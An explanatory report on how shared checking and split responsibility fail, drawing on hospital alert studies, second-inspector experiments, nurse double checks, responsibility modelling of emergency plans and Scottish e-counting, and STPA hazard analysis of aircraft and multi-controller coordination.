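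The stakes were real. Of the 92 results without timely follow-up, 26 led to a new diagnosis, and 11 of those were cancer.

But the hospital sent second alerts when the person who ordered the test was less likely to be around, rather than at random. Trainees spent between half a day and a day in the clinic every two weeks, and 49% of the alerts about tests they had ordered went unopened. If all 192 of those tests produced a second alert, as the hospital's rules specified, they account for nearly all of the raw difference in opening. Among the remaining double alerts, 12.5% went unopened, against 12.0% of single ones. The difference in follow-up is also less certain than the odds ratio suggests, because the raw gap between 6.6% and 8.7% could easily be chance and the odds double only after adjustment.

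Doctors could read the report elsewhere in the record, so an unopened alert did not always mean that the patient had been neglected. The rate of missed follow-up was similar whether or not anyone had opened the alert. Some doctors may have received too many alerts to open them all. *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* reports that focus groups of staff at two veterans' facilities complained of large numbers of alerts they thought unnecessary.

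The study is therefore weak evidence that a second recipient makes things worse, but much better evidence that a second recipient adds little when nobody has said who should act. Even excluding the trainees' tests, both doctors left an alert unopened about as often as one doctor alone did, as would be expected if the two doctors' failures were completely dependent. A trainee's absence can't explain this. If the regular doctors had opened 88% of these alerts, as recipients of single alerts did, at most 12% could have gone unopened, whatever the trainees did.

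Singh and colleagues recommended that every institution publish a rule on whether the ordering doctor or the patient's regular doctor must act. Radiology departments have been slow to settle even the earlier step of how to warn the doctor who ordered the scan. *The rules of actionable reporting* describes a poll of 96 delegates at a 2026 European radiology congress, in which 45% had no formal policy for these warnings.

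### Experiments on shared checking

Experiments that randomly assign people to work alone or with a partner can separate the effect of sharing a duty from the effect of who shares it, which hospital records can't do. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone. In classic studies, people pulled less hard on a rope and clapped more quietly when others joined in.

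The results are worst when two people monitor the same thing at the same time. Cymek reviews two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In experiments with a simulated chemical plant, people checked the automation's decisions less often when they had a partner. In one of these experiments, the two partners together did not check significantly more decisions than one person working alone.

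When two people check in sequence, much depends on whether the second can see what the first found. Cymek's two 2024 experiments tested this with imitation mammograms. Participants searched 320 blurred images for a rotated E among similar Fs. They used the mouse to sharpen one small area at a time, so the computer could record where they looked and for how long. Only one image in ten contained a target. Some participants worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair.

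In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. In the other, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but were scripted. The fictitious partner found every target in the first three quarters of the session and none in the last quarter, as if a reliable colleague had become tired.

| | Marks hidden: targets found, of 9 | Marks visible: targets found in last quarter, of 9 | Marks visible: seconds per image | Marks visible: false alarms |
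|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 3.58 | 3.21 | 7.6 | 1.58 |
| First inspector | 4.47 | 4.00 | 8.9 | 3.84 |
| Second inspector | 4.10 | 3.05 | 7.0 | 0.42 |
| Pair combined | 6.38 | 6.06 | 16.0 | 4.28 |

When the marks were hidden, the inspectors did not loaf. Both worked as long as people on their own, and each found slightly more, though that difference could be chance. A pair found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person. That is more than the 64% or so expected from two people who each find 40% independently.

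When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors and raised far fewer false alarms. But they were not significantly worse than people working alone. The effect was much larger in an earlier experiment by Cymek and a colleague, where participants had other tasks to do at the same time. Those who followed a highly reliable partner checked substantially less. Cymek thinks the heavier workload may explain the difference.

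The pairs' good results need some caution because no two participants worked together. Their computers were not connected, and Cymek added up the finds of a first and a second inspector afterwards. This is fair when the marks are hidden, since the partners would have had no contact anyway. In the other experiment, the second inspectors were reacting to a flawless partner, but their finds were combined with those of first inspectors who had caught fewer than half the targets. A real second inspector would have seen those poorer marks and might have tried harder.

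Pairs also spent about twice as long on each image as individuals did. The experiments didn't test individuals with twice the time, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the second person rather than the extra time.

A second checker's effort seems to depend more on the first checker's record than on their reputation. In a document-checking study that Cymek describes, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. In a study of ultrasound images of copper parts, researchers told some second inspectors that their colleague, who had found only 66% of the flaws, was very experienced. Those inspectors did no worse than inspectors who were told nothing about the colleague. Second checkers are therefore most likely to loaf when the first checker is nearly always right, and so may miss the rare mistakes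 they are there to catch.

One of the two checkers is often a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others believed a robot arm had already inspected their boards. The robot's marks were correct for three quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for people working with the robot.

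Both groups searched for the same length of time and uncovered about the same area. They also gave similar ratings of how hard they had tried and how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues suggest that those with the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a manager who measures time on task would not notice the problem.

These figures give a rough value for THERP's *a*. People missed about 15% of the five defects when working alone and 34% after the robot had missed them. Solving 0.34 = *a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.15 gives *a* ≈ 0.22, which is between moderate and high dependence. This is only one small experiment, and the evidence for the difference is not strong. The reported *p*-value of 0.029 appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

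The students were still useful. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects in the session, and if the students left its correct marks in place, the final total averaged about 94. Students working alone found about 77 of the 96, or 80%.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine, particularly when someone has to calculate the dose. The nurses may each work out the dose separately from the prescription and then compare answers, or one may show the other a finished calculation and a filled syringe and ask whether it looks right.

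Two nurses come close to the independent inspectors, who together catch 91%, only when the second nurse does the calculation separately. In the other version, the second nurse sees the first nurse's answer before checking it. Air Canada's captain also started from an existing answer at Montreal, where he checked the multiplication but missed the wrong conversion factor. Swain and Guttmann estimate a miss rate of 50% for a two-person team in which one person reads the instructions aloud and also checks what the other does.

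Interviews with hospital staff suggest that double checks degrade in this way. According to Cymek, the interview studies found that people felt less individual responsibility, made less effort, skipped the check when short of time, and deferred to the more senior person. Deference is a particular problem because it is one-sided. A junior nurse may accept a wrong dose from a senior colleague who would have questioned the same dose from the junior nurse.

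The effects of skipped and superficial checks compound. If nurses do the second check 80% of the time, and it catches half of the errors when they do, it catches 40% of the errors that reach it. A hospital that assumed the check was always done, was independent and missed only 10% of errors would expect it to catch 90%.

Interviews can show how a check fails, but not how often it fails or whether it reduces the number of wrong doses patients receive. Observers have to watch nurses prepare and give medicines, record which kind of check they perform, and compare each dose with the prescription to measure that. Simply comparing double-checked doses with others would mislead, because hospitals reserve double checks for the more dangerous medicines and the harder calculations. Signatures can't replace observation, because two signatures look the same whether the second nurse recalculated the dose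 or glanced at it.

### When a second checker is worth having

Swain and Guttmann call it a misconception that checking does more harm than good by making workers careless, and the arithmetic mostly supports them. If a worker makes errors at rate *e* and the checker misses a fraction *m* of them, the rate after checking is *e* × *m*. Checking backfires only if the worker's error rate rises by a factor of more than 1/*m*. The rate would have to rise more than tenfold with a checker who misses 10% of errors, and more than double with one who misses half. Cymek's first inspectors did not become less careful.

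False alarms are often the bigger problem. Suppose that 4 in every 1,000 women who attend breast screening have cancer, and that a radiologist catches 70% of cancers and wrongly recalls 5% of healthy women. The figures in this table apply if two radiologists make their mistakes independently.

| | Cancers found, of 4 | Healthy women recalled, of 996 |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 2.8 | 50 |
| Two, and either can recall | 3.6 | 97 |
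| Two, and both must agree | 2.0 | 2.5 |

When either radiologist can recall a patient, the second reader finds less than one additional cancer per 1,000 women and adds about 47 false recalls. That may well be worthwhile, since a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary appointment. When both must agree, the pair finds fewer cancers than one radiologist would. Requiring agreement makes sense when acting wrongly is more dangerous than failing to act, as with launching a weapon or acting on a match from an AI system, which some laws require two people to confirm first. The studies of real mammography that Cymek reviews had mixed results. Some found a small gain in detection from a second reader, others found none, and in one the additional false alarms outweighed the additional cancers found.

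Hiding the first checker's answer is the most direct way to keep the second checker independent, and it suits calculations and searches in which the two can compare results afterwards. But it can lead to more false alarms. Cymek's second inspectors raised very few when they could see their partner's marks, and in a Dutch mammography study, checkers who couldn't see each other's results found slightly more cancers but also raised slightly more false alarms. Hiding and showing results worked almost equally well in Cymek's simple task. The case for hiding them is stronger when the checkers are busy with other work and the first one is nearly always right.

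People also work harder when others can see their individual contributions. Cymek's first inspectors, who believed that a colleague would see their marks, spent 8.9 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Second inspectors usually lack that incentive, because if they find nothing, nobody can tell whether they looked. Airport security deals with this by projecting fictitious weapons into some X-ray images, which makes targets less rare and can also show which screeners are finding them. Hospitals could add wrong doses to training exercises for the same purpose, but should not do so on working wards. Cymek suggests letting trainees recheck the work of someone who is good but fallible, so that they learn from experience that a second look catches mistakes.

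Research on loafing finds less of it when each person's contribution is unique, so giving the checkers distinct duties reduces the temptation to rely on each other. One nurse might calculate the dose from the prescription while the other confirms the patient's identity, allergies and last dose. But then each item has only one checker. To keep the redundancy, both have to check the same result by different methods, as when one person calculates how much fuel an aircraft needs and another measures what is in the tanks.

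## Finding gaps with responsibility models

A second check helps only if somebody has assigned it, and in a large organisation it can be hard to tell whether anyone has. Responsibility modelling is a way to find out in advance. An analyst draws a diagram of who holds which duty and what they need to carry it out, then looks for places where a duty could fail.

Researchers applied responsibility modelling to a flood plan for Carlisle, a city in northern England. Someone had to collect information about evacuees, but the plan did not name an agency to do it. *Formalised responsibility modelling for automated socio-technical systems analysis* (Simpson, 2017) reports that all the organisations involved had assumed the information would already be available.

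### Drawing the diagram

*Responsibility Modelling*, by Lock, Sommerville and Storer, sets out the drawing conventions. Each duty goes in a box with rounded corners, each agent's name in angle brackets and each resource's name in square brackets. Resources can be physical, such as a vehicle, or information, such as a list of addresses. A "responsible for" line joins an agent to a duty, a "has" line joins a resource to the agent or duty that uses it, and a "subordinate to" line joins an agent to its superior.

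The analyst draws on written procedures, interviews and observation of people at work. For each duty, the analyst asks what information the holder needs, where it comes from and how it arrives. The analyst also asks what the holder records and why, how that record reaches other people, and what happens if information is missing, wrong, late or early. These questions reveal the design's assumptions about communication.

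The next step is mostly counting. The analyst can make a table with a row for each duty and a column for each agent, with a 1 wherever an agent holds a duty and a 0 everywhere else. If a row adds up to 0, no agent holds that duty. If it adds up to 2 or more, the duty is either joint or an overlap, and the analyst has to ask the holders how they divide the work. A high column total suggests that the agent is overloaded. The "subordinate to" lines show whether the holders of a shared duty have a common manager who could settle a dispute.

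Counting holders works only if the parties agree on what goes in the table. In the British blood test case, the GP's table and the patient's would each have shown exactly one holder for the follow-up, so neither would have shown a gap. The analyst can avoid missing such gaps by asking each party to fill in the table separately and comparing the answers.

### Asking how each part could fail

A duty can have a holder and still fail. Boeing's rules specified who should open and close a door plug, and the bolts went missing because nobody filed a record. To find such problems, Lock, Storer and Sommerville (2009), in *Responsibility Modelling for Risk Analysis*, adapted a technique called HAZOPS, which the company ICI developed for chemical plants. The analyst takes each item and each line in the diagram and considers six keywords:

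- Early: it happens before it is needed.
- Late: it happens after it was needed.
- Never: it does not happen.
- Incapable: it was planned but cannot take place.
- Insufficient: it happens at the wrong level, for example with too few staff.
- Impaired: it happens in the wrong way.

For each combination that seems worth pursuing, the analyst writes a risk clause. This one comes from the flood research.

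| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The item or line in question | The register of people at risk, which the council shares with the emergency services |
| Hazard | The keyword | Late |
| Condition | The circumstances | A flood |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity | Medium likelihood, severe |
| Consequences | Effects on the wider system | Delays to the evacuation, which may cost lives |
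| Recommended action | How to avoid the hazard or limit the harm | Keep copies of the register in several places |

The risk field contains words instead of probabilities because the method is meant for people without training in risk analysis, who could not estimate probabilities consistently.

A clause can attach to an item or to a line, and where it attaches affects who is answerable. If a manager allocates equipment too late, the clause attaches to the "has" line, and the person who received the equipment is not at fault. If that person had the equipment but used it too late, the clause attaches to the equipment, and they may have to answer for the delay.

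How useful the recommended action is depends on how well the analyst understands what causes the hazard. Lock and colleagues also wrote a clause for an incorrect register and recommended updating it more often. But they had found that lists in the area treated caravan parks as uninhabited. More frequent updates would not help caravan residents unless someone was responsible for counting them.

At Boeing's factory, applying "never" to the removal record would have led an analyst to ask what happens when nobody files one. That combination is easy to pick out after the accident, but a diagram with 50 items yields 300 combinations of item and keyword, not counting those for its lines, and most of them reveal no gap.

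### Scotland's electronic vote count

The main case study for the hazard step is the Scottish elections of May 2007, in which scanners counted the paper ballots. Lock and colleagues were official observers, with access to training materials, polling stations and the counts.

At earlier elections, officials from the political parties had informally checked for fraud by watching the count and keeping their own tallies, which usually came within 5–10% of the result. The scanners were too fast for anyone to keep a tally, and the officials discovered this only once the count was under way. A diagram would have shown that the officials depended on the same machines as the supplier's technicians, whom they would not normally meet. Simpson adds that the technicians were concentrating on keeping the machines running and did not realise that their adjustments could make the officials suspect manipulation.

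Like the flight engineer's calculations at Air Canada, the tally disappeared when a machine took over the work around it. The tally would have been even easier to overlook because it was an informal practice, and an analyst working only from official procedures might have left it out of the diagram.

The software passed doubtful ballots to council staff, who settled the easy ones and sent the rest to the returning officer (the official in charge of the count) and the officer's deputies. Many ballots were doubtful only because the scanner had picked up a fold in the paper as a line. But council staff often could not tell, because their screens showed only part of each ballot. The returning officers' workload rose dramatically, and they had to move between duties in different parts of the hall. In Edinburgh, there were so many doubtful ballots that the database eventually crashed, and the count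 stopped until the next day.

The returning officers had broadly the same duties as in a manual count, so counting their duties would not have predicted the overload. Only the number of ballots had changed. If a returning officer takes 10 seconds to settle each doubtful ballot, they can settle 360 an hour. If 500 arrive every hour, the queue grows by 140 an hour, however clear the responsibilities are. The diagram cannot show these rates. The keyword "insufficient" can prompt an analyst to ask about them, but the numbers have to come from a trial or an estimate.

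Speed also undermined the checks on doubtful ballots. Two operators sat at each screen while party officials watched and could object. As the operators got used to the work, they began deciding a ballot about every two seconds, and the software let them go back only one ballot. An observer therefore had about four seconds to read a ballot, disagree and speak up. Lock and colleagues conclude that both safeguards, the second operator and the party observers, failed because of the speed. The two checks were highly dependent, in the sense used in the previous section.

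Lock and colleagues believe responsibility models could have exposed many of these problems before the election. Their study cannot test this, because they built the models knowing what had gone wrong. Other observers found serious faults without such models. The Open Rights Group's *Election Report* (2007) states that the group "cannot express confidence" in the results for the areas it observed in England and Scotland.

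A responsibility model might also have missed some problems. According to EDRi's *Failure of the Scottish e-counting system*, a visiting American expert complained that there were no uniform standards for rejecting votes. Every count had someone responsible for judging doubtful ballots, so a diagram of one count would have looked complete.

### Partners with no common manager

The six keywords describe ways a party can fail to do what it agreed to do, but a business partner can also change the agreement or leave. Greenwood and Sommerville (2011), in *Responsibility Modelling for the Sociotechnical Risk Analysis of Coalitions of Systems*, therefore added a seventh keyword, "changes", for permanent changes. They use "coalition" for a group of systems that work together because it suits each owner's interests, without an overarching mission.

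Greenwood and Sommerville's case study was a British IT company with about 30 employees. It ran a system that let an oil and gas company monitor its offshore operations, and was considering moving this system from its own data centre to Amazon's cloud service. They drew one diagram of the existing arrangement and another of the proposed one, and compared them.

The company's support manager was responsible for solving customers' problems promptly, and would still be responsible after the move. But the manager would then depend on Amazon's support staff, whom the company did not control. A duty without the power to carry it out is one of the defects on Sommerville's list.

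Greenwood and Sommerville then applied the keywords to each dependency between organisations and found 14 risks. One was that Amazon might change its prices, or announce a change only after making it, so that the company's bills to its customers no longer matched its costs. Another was that Amazon might withdraw a service underlying something the company had already sold. They rated this second risk unlikely but severe, and recommended finding another way to provide the service and considering a plan for moving to a different supplier.

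Unlike the Scottish study, this one listed risks in advance, so hindsight could not have shaped the list. But it reports no later events to compare with the 14 risks, so we can't tell how many were real or how many others it missed.

It also gives only one party's view. Greenwood and Sommerville interviewed six of the IT company's staff but did not have permission to speak to its suppliers or customers. Their list of risks includes competitors offering rival support services, which the customer might see as a benefit. *Modelling in Practice*, a chapter that analyses the production of the book it appears in, argues more generally that such an account "is never neutral" and has political effects.

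People may also have good reasons to keep quiet. Sommerville and colleagues observed a hospital at work and learned that nurses were withholding updates from the bed database. If an analyst had asked the nurses to describe their duties for a diagram that managers would read, they might well have given the official version.

### Letting software search the diagram

Large diagrams are hard to check by eye, and different researchers have drawn them in different ways. Simpson gave the notation exact rules so that software could analyse the diagrams. The rules split "responsible for" into two relations. An agent "holds" a duty if the agent must answer for it, and a duty "requires" an agent if it cannot be carried out without that agent. Simpson's software runs five checks.

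| Check | What the software looks for |
|---|---|
| Unassignment | Duties with no agent, and resources that nobody produces |
| Overload | Agents involved in more than a set number of duties |
| Reliance | All the other agents that an agent needs, directly or indirectly, to meet its own duties |
| Criticality | The agent, resource or duty whose loss would cause the most duties to fail |
| Discharge | Duties that cannot be met, for example after the analyst switches off one agent |

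Two of Sommerville's defects are missing from this table. Software cannot reliably detect a duplicated duty, because the diagram looks the same whether two agents have agreed to share a duty or each thinks it is theirs alone. It also cannot detect an uncommunicated duty, because a line from an agent to a duty does not show whether anyone has told the agent about it.

Simpson tested the software on the 2006 emergency plan for the area around the Hunterston nuclear power stations in Scotland. The plan ran to more than 100 pages and listed 16 agencies. The software found that the plan assigned nobody to two duties at the rest centres for evacuees: disposing of contaminated clothing, and providing showers and clean clothes. It also identified declaring an emergency as the most critical step. Only the site's emergency controller or a deputy could do this, and the plan had no alternative if an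 accident incapacitated them.

Simpson found another problem just by reading the plan closely enough to diagram it. The plan relied on the Ministry of Defence to help monitor radiation, but the ministry was not on the plan's distribution list. A 2015 revision removed the ministry and added more neighbouring councils and health boards to the list. The revised plan still had no other way to declare an emergency.

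Earlier researchers had attended two live exercises based on the plan, and their notes allow a partial check on the model. Poor communication was the most serious problem in the exercises. In one, the nuclear inspectorate's telephone lines were down. In the other, agencies in the same control room passed messages on carbon paper because they had no way to send them electronically. Simpson's model included little about communication because the plan did not specify which channels people would use. The exercises provided some evidence that the police were overloaded, consistent with the software's warning. But they did not test the rest centres or remove the emergency controller, so they could not confirm the model's most specific findings.

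### Where timing matters

Simpson also modelled TCAS, the collision-avoidance system involved at Überlingen, and discussed the model with an airline captain and an air traffic controller. The automated checks on the first version revealed little that was not already in the international manual. They flagged the TCAS unit as overloaded, although its designers built it to do many things at once.

Here too, reading the documents closely was more productive than running the software. One chapter of the manual tells pilots to contact the controller immediately after responding to a TCAS order. Another tells them to do so as soon as the order prevents them from following the controller's instruction. Under the first wording, pilots may finish the manoeuvre before they report it, and until then the controller is mistaken about what the aircraft is doing.

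The notation can show that the pilots have a duty to report, but not whether the report will come in time. Simpson's rules treat a duty as met if the holder carries it out "eventually", meaning within whatever period suits the situation. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported their descent only 13 seconds before the collision. A diagram would show that they carried out their duty. The keyword "late" might lead an analyst to ask about the delay, but working out its effect requires a timeline.

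The captain and the controller also corrected the model. It assigned some duties to the pilot flying the aircraft, but in practice either pilot may carry them out, and the two sometimes swap roles during a flight. It also left out the crew's duty to tell the controller when they had finished the manoeuvre. An apparent gap can therefore be a mistake in the diagram, so people who know the work need to check the diagram before anyone reassigns duties.

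### Comparisons with other methods

The most direct comparison is from Hunterston, but it only compares two versions of the same method. An earlier team had drawn 26 diagrams of the emergency plan without following formal rules. Simpson built a new model and reports finding the same main problems and several more. The older diagrams contained more detail, but the team had not linked them, so nobody could trace a failure from one to the next. The earlier team never published its study, and Simpson judged the old model as well as building the new one.

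Greenwood and Sommerville argue that responsibility models suit coalitions better than two other techniques, including STAMP, the basis of a hazard analysis called STPA. They say that people find it natural to talk about responsibilities and that the diagrams are fairly quick to draw. They did not try the other techniques on the same case.

The best evidence that such an analysis can predict trouble comes from an older, simpler study by Harper and Newman, which Simpson summarises. While a multinational company was installing a new data system, they mapped the duties its staff felt they had, including some that appeared in no formal process. The system did not support those duties, and Harper and Newman correctly predicted that the staff would reject it.

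Simpson acknowledges that people who knew the field well might have reached many of the early case studies' insights without the method. To test this, researchers could give two teams the same emergency plan before a live exercise and ask only one to draw a responsibility model. Each team would list the problems it expected, and the researchers would compare the lists with what went wrong.

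## Hazard analysis of several controllers acting together (STPA)

A responsibility model shows who should act but gives little help in working out how two parties' actions combine. In 2012 a Tupolev aircraft landed softly in Moscow in a crosswind. Its thrust reversers slow the aircraft by turning the engines' thrust forwards. This is dangerous in the air, so the reversers would not open until switches registered weight on the wheels, and this time the landing was so soft that they did not. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual, so they raised the engine power to stop sooner. With the reversers closed, the power drove the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

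Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe this accident in their handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and say that no component failed. Many older methods divide a system into components, estimate how often each one fails and combine the results. That works only if the components behave the same way together as they do alone. STPA instead treats safety as a control problem. A controller is any person or machine that issues commands to a process based on feedback. The analyst looks for circumstances in which those commands would cause harm.

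### The four steps

Analysts first decide which losses to prevent, such as deaths or damage to an aircraft, and which hazards could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss if conditions are bad enough, such as an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. Brake failure is only one possible cause of that hazard, and an analyst who started with brake failure could easily overlook an accident like the one in Moscow.

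Next, they draw a control structure, a diagram with commands running down and feedback running up. The handbook's main example is an airliner's wheel brakes. The crew can brake by hand or arm the autobrake, an automatic controller, to brake on landing. They must also monitor the automatic system and take over if it malfunctions. An arrow means only that the design includes a way to send a command or a report. Leveson and Thomas warn that it does not mean anyone will obey the command, or that the report will be accurate or arrive in time. In STPA, the analyst therefore has to question both the compliance assumption and the communication assumption.

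In the third step, the analyst takes each command and asks when it would be unsafe. There are four ways:

- The controller does not give the command. The autobrake is armed but does not brake after landing.
- The controller gives it when it causes a hazard. The autobrake brakes during a normal take-off, or brakes too weakly on landing.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order. The autobrake starts braking too long after touchdown.
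- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The autobrake releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Leveson and Thomas say that these categories provably cover every form an unsafe command can take, but an analyst may still miss some of the circumstances in which a command is unsafe. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to the risk of losing control of AI, points out that a command is rarely unsafe in itself, so the circumstances matter. Analysts then turn each unsafe command into a constraint, such as "the autobrake must not brake during a normal take-off".

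The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might have no effect. Often the controller is wrong about the process. For example, an armed autobrake may not brake because its software still registers the aircraft as airborne. The analyst must also explain that error. On a wet runway the wheels may slide instead of spinning, so the speed sensors don't detect the landing. A controller may also assume that an earlier command worked when nothing has confirmed it.

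Analysts include an unsafe command even if the system has a safeguard against it, because the safeguard may not work on the day.

### Failures that exist only in combination

In Moscow, the danger came from combining high engine power with closed reversers. High power would have slowed the aircraft if the reversers had been open. With the engines idling, closed reversers would have weakened the braking but would not have pushed the aircraft forward.

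Ordinary STPA can describe this, because the circumstances of an unsafe command can include what another controller is doing. An analyst could write "the crew selects high power while the reversers are closed". But the four categories concern one controller's command and don't prompt the analyst to consider the second controller.

Writing constraints for one controller at a time can also create a hazard. An analyst who studies each of the two carers separately finds that not giving the patient's evening tablet is unsafe, and writes for each one that the carer must give the tablet when it is due. If both carers obey, the patient gets two tablets. The correct constraint applies to the pair and requires that exactly one of them give the tablet. Neither carer can follow it without knowing what the other has done.

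Leveson and Thomas warn that when two controllers act on the same process without communicating, responsibility can become diffused and each may make false assumptions about what the other will do. They also give a good reason to choose this arrangement. If several operators can each abort a dangerous operation, nobody has to wait for permission. Aborting is also usually safe to repeat, so the overlap does little harm.

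### What coordination needs

Kip Johnson extended STPA to cover coordination in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, a 2017 doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The thesis adds steps for finding out how poor coordination could lead to unsafe commands. To guide the analysis, it provides four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements that coordination depends on, including authority, communication, common understanding and predictability.

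An analyst goes through the elements and asks how a weakness in each could produce an unsafe command. The Überlingen collision shows the kind of question each one raises:

- Authority: do the parties know whose command prevails? The pilots' written guidance left this unclear.
- Communication: can each party learn in time what the others have decided? The controller never learned of the TCAS orders.
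- Common understanding: do the parties have the same picture of the situation? The controller thought the Boeing was still level.
- Predictability: can each party foresee what the others will do? The Boeing's crew could not foresee the Tupolev's descent.

Communication is only one item in the list, and Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) stress in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* that it is not the same as coordination. Ships' crews who follow right-of-way rules coordinate without talking to each other. The Zurich controller and the Tupolev's crew talked, but their conversation made things worse.

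Johnson tried the extension on plans to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside other military and civil traffic. He identified hazardous scenarios and made recommendations that were not in the official hazard analysis. He also adapted a related accident-investigation method and applied it to a 2003 friendly-fire incident in Iraq involving a Patriot missile, where he identified contributing causes and made recommendations that were not in the official investigations. In both cases, however, he was comparing his own method with analyses that others had already finished, and in the Patriot case he also knew the outcome.

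### Searching the combinations

Johnson's elements help explain why coordination fails. Andrew Kopeikin, also at MIT, developed STPA-Teaming, a systematic way to list dangerous combinations of commands, and described it in a doctoral thesis (Kopeikin, 2024).

The analyst begins by describing how the controllers are related. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, give seven dimensions for this:

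- Type: the controllers are people, machines or a mixture.
- Hierarchy: one supervises the other, they are peers, or the arrangement is mixed.
- Intent: they cooperate, oppose each other or have mixed motives.
- Connectivity: links join all of them, only neighbouring ones, or none.
- Information exchange: they send messages, only observe each other, or have to predict what the others will do.
- Roles: designers fix them in advance, they change during operation, or the parties improvise.
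- Origin: the designers developed the controllers together, or the controllers first meet in operation.

On these dimensions, the two TCAS units at Überlingen were both machines and cooperated as peers, with an active link and prescribed roles. TCAS and the Zurich controller had the same aim but no link. The collision came from the relationship between TCAS and the controller, which a study of TCAS equipment alone would leave out.

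Kopeikin and colleagues then define nine dynamics, or ways in which controllers work together. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| Dynamic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral coordination | Controllers coordinate without either commanding the other | Two TCAS units choose opposite directions |
| Mutually closing control loops | One controller helps complete another's cycle of command and feedback | A spotter tells a crane driver where the load is |
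| Cognitive alignment | Controllers have matching pictures of the process and of each other | Two nurses agree on which doses a patient has had |
| Shared authority | More than one controller may give a command | The crew and the autobrake can both brake |
| Transfer of authority | One controller passes a command to another | A night doctor takes over a ward |
| Dynamic authority | What a controller may decide changes during operation | A drone may choose its own route after losing contact |
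| Dynamic hierarchy | Controllers change who commands whom | Two pilots in formation swap the lead |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave | Another drone joins a swarm |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers come and go | Zurich's telephone lines go down and come back |

Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature in this way. In their sample, systems not yet in service had more of these dynamics than those already flying. They warn that the sample does not represent all systems, but it suggests that designers are planning more complicated teamwork than they have yet had to make safe.

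To find unsafe combinations of commands, the analyst lists them all in a table like a truth table. If two controllers can each give two commands, and each command is either given or not, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. For each one, the analyst asks in what circumstances it would lead to a hazard. A second table, with eight rows, covers the order of commands, such as one controller stopping its command before the other starts. The analyst uses the two tables to find gaps, overlaps and faulty transfers, and also looks for mismatches in authority, such as when the controller that needs to act does not have permission.

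With one command the table is short enough to show whole. Here the crew and the autobrake can both apply the wheel brakes.

| Who brakes | After landing | During a normal take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Hazard: the aircraft does not slow enough | Safe |
| Only the crew | Safe if the braking is strong enough | Hazard |
| Only the autobrake | Safe if the braking is strong enough | Hazard |
| Both | Safe only if the system combines the two commands properly | Hazard |
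| Transfer: autobrake stops, then crew starts | Hazard while nobody brakes | Hazard |
| Transfer: crew starts, then autobrake stops | Same as "both" until the autobrake stops | Hazard |

An analyst could fill in the take-off column by looking at one controller at a time, since any braking is dangerous whoever commands it. After landing, though, a lack of braking by the crew is dangerous only if the autobrake isn't braking either. The transfer rows also depend on timing. An aircraft that lands at 70 metres per second covers about 210 metres of runway in three seconds without braking. If the command were instead to give a dose of insulin, an overlap during the transfer would be worse than a short delay.

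Finally, the analyst uses the nine dynamics to look for causes. Suppose neither controller brakes after landing. The crew may think the autobrake is armed when it is not, which is a failure of cognitive alignment. Or they may have switched it off to brake by hand and then been distracted by a radio call, which is a failed transfer. The two failures need different remedies. A clearer display of whether the autobrake is armed would help with the first, and a design that keeps braking until the crew's own braking takes effect would help with the second.

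The tables grow quickly because *n* controllers that can each give *m* commands have 2^(*n* × *m*) possible combinations of commands. Five controllers with four commands each have 1,048,576. Kopeikin's algorithm uses abstraction to manage this growth, and software can automate part of the analysis.

In STPA, abstraction means treating several things as one until the differences between them matter. Leveson and Thomas, for instance, begin with a single "flight crew" and separate the pilots later. This can reduce the number of combinations an analyst has to examine. If the analyst treats the five controllers as one team and asks only whether the team gives each of the four commands, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. These would reveal when nobody gives a command, but not when several members give the same one. Distinguishing between nobody, one member and several members giving each command produces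 3⁴ = 81 combinations, which is still manageable. The analyst then needs to work out who does what only in the combinations that look dangerous.

Grouping the team's members saves the analyst work only if they can be treated as interchangeable. If one member has worse information or less authority than the rest, "one member gives the command" may be safe or unsafe depending on who gives it, and the analyst has to consider the members separately again.

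### Trials on crews and drones

Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a proposed team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that had already been through a hazard analysis, and found causal factors that the earlier analysis had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis of any system tends to find something new. A fairer test would give another group of analysts the same number of additional hours with ordinary STPA and compare the causal factors each group found.

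*System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (Bishop, 2024) applies STPA to an early design in which aircraft exchange data by laser. The link requires precise pointing and a clear line of sight, so the aircraft have to coordinate to establish and maintain it while they fly. The analysis produced scenarios in which the link fails through poor coordination, as well as scenarios in which a single component or controller is at fault.

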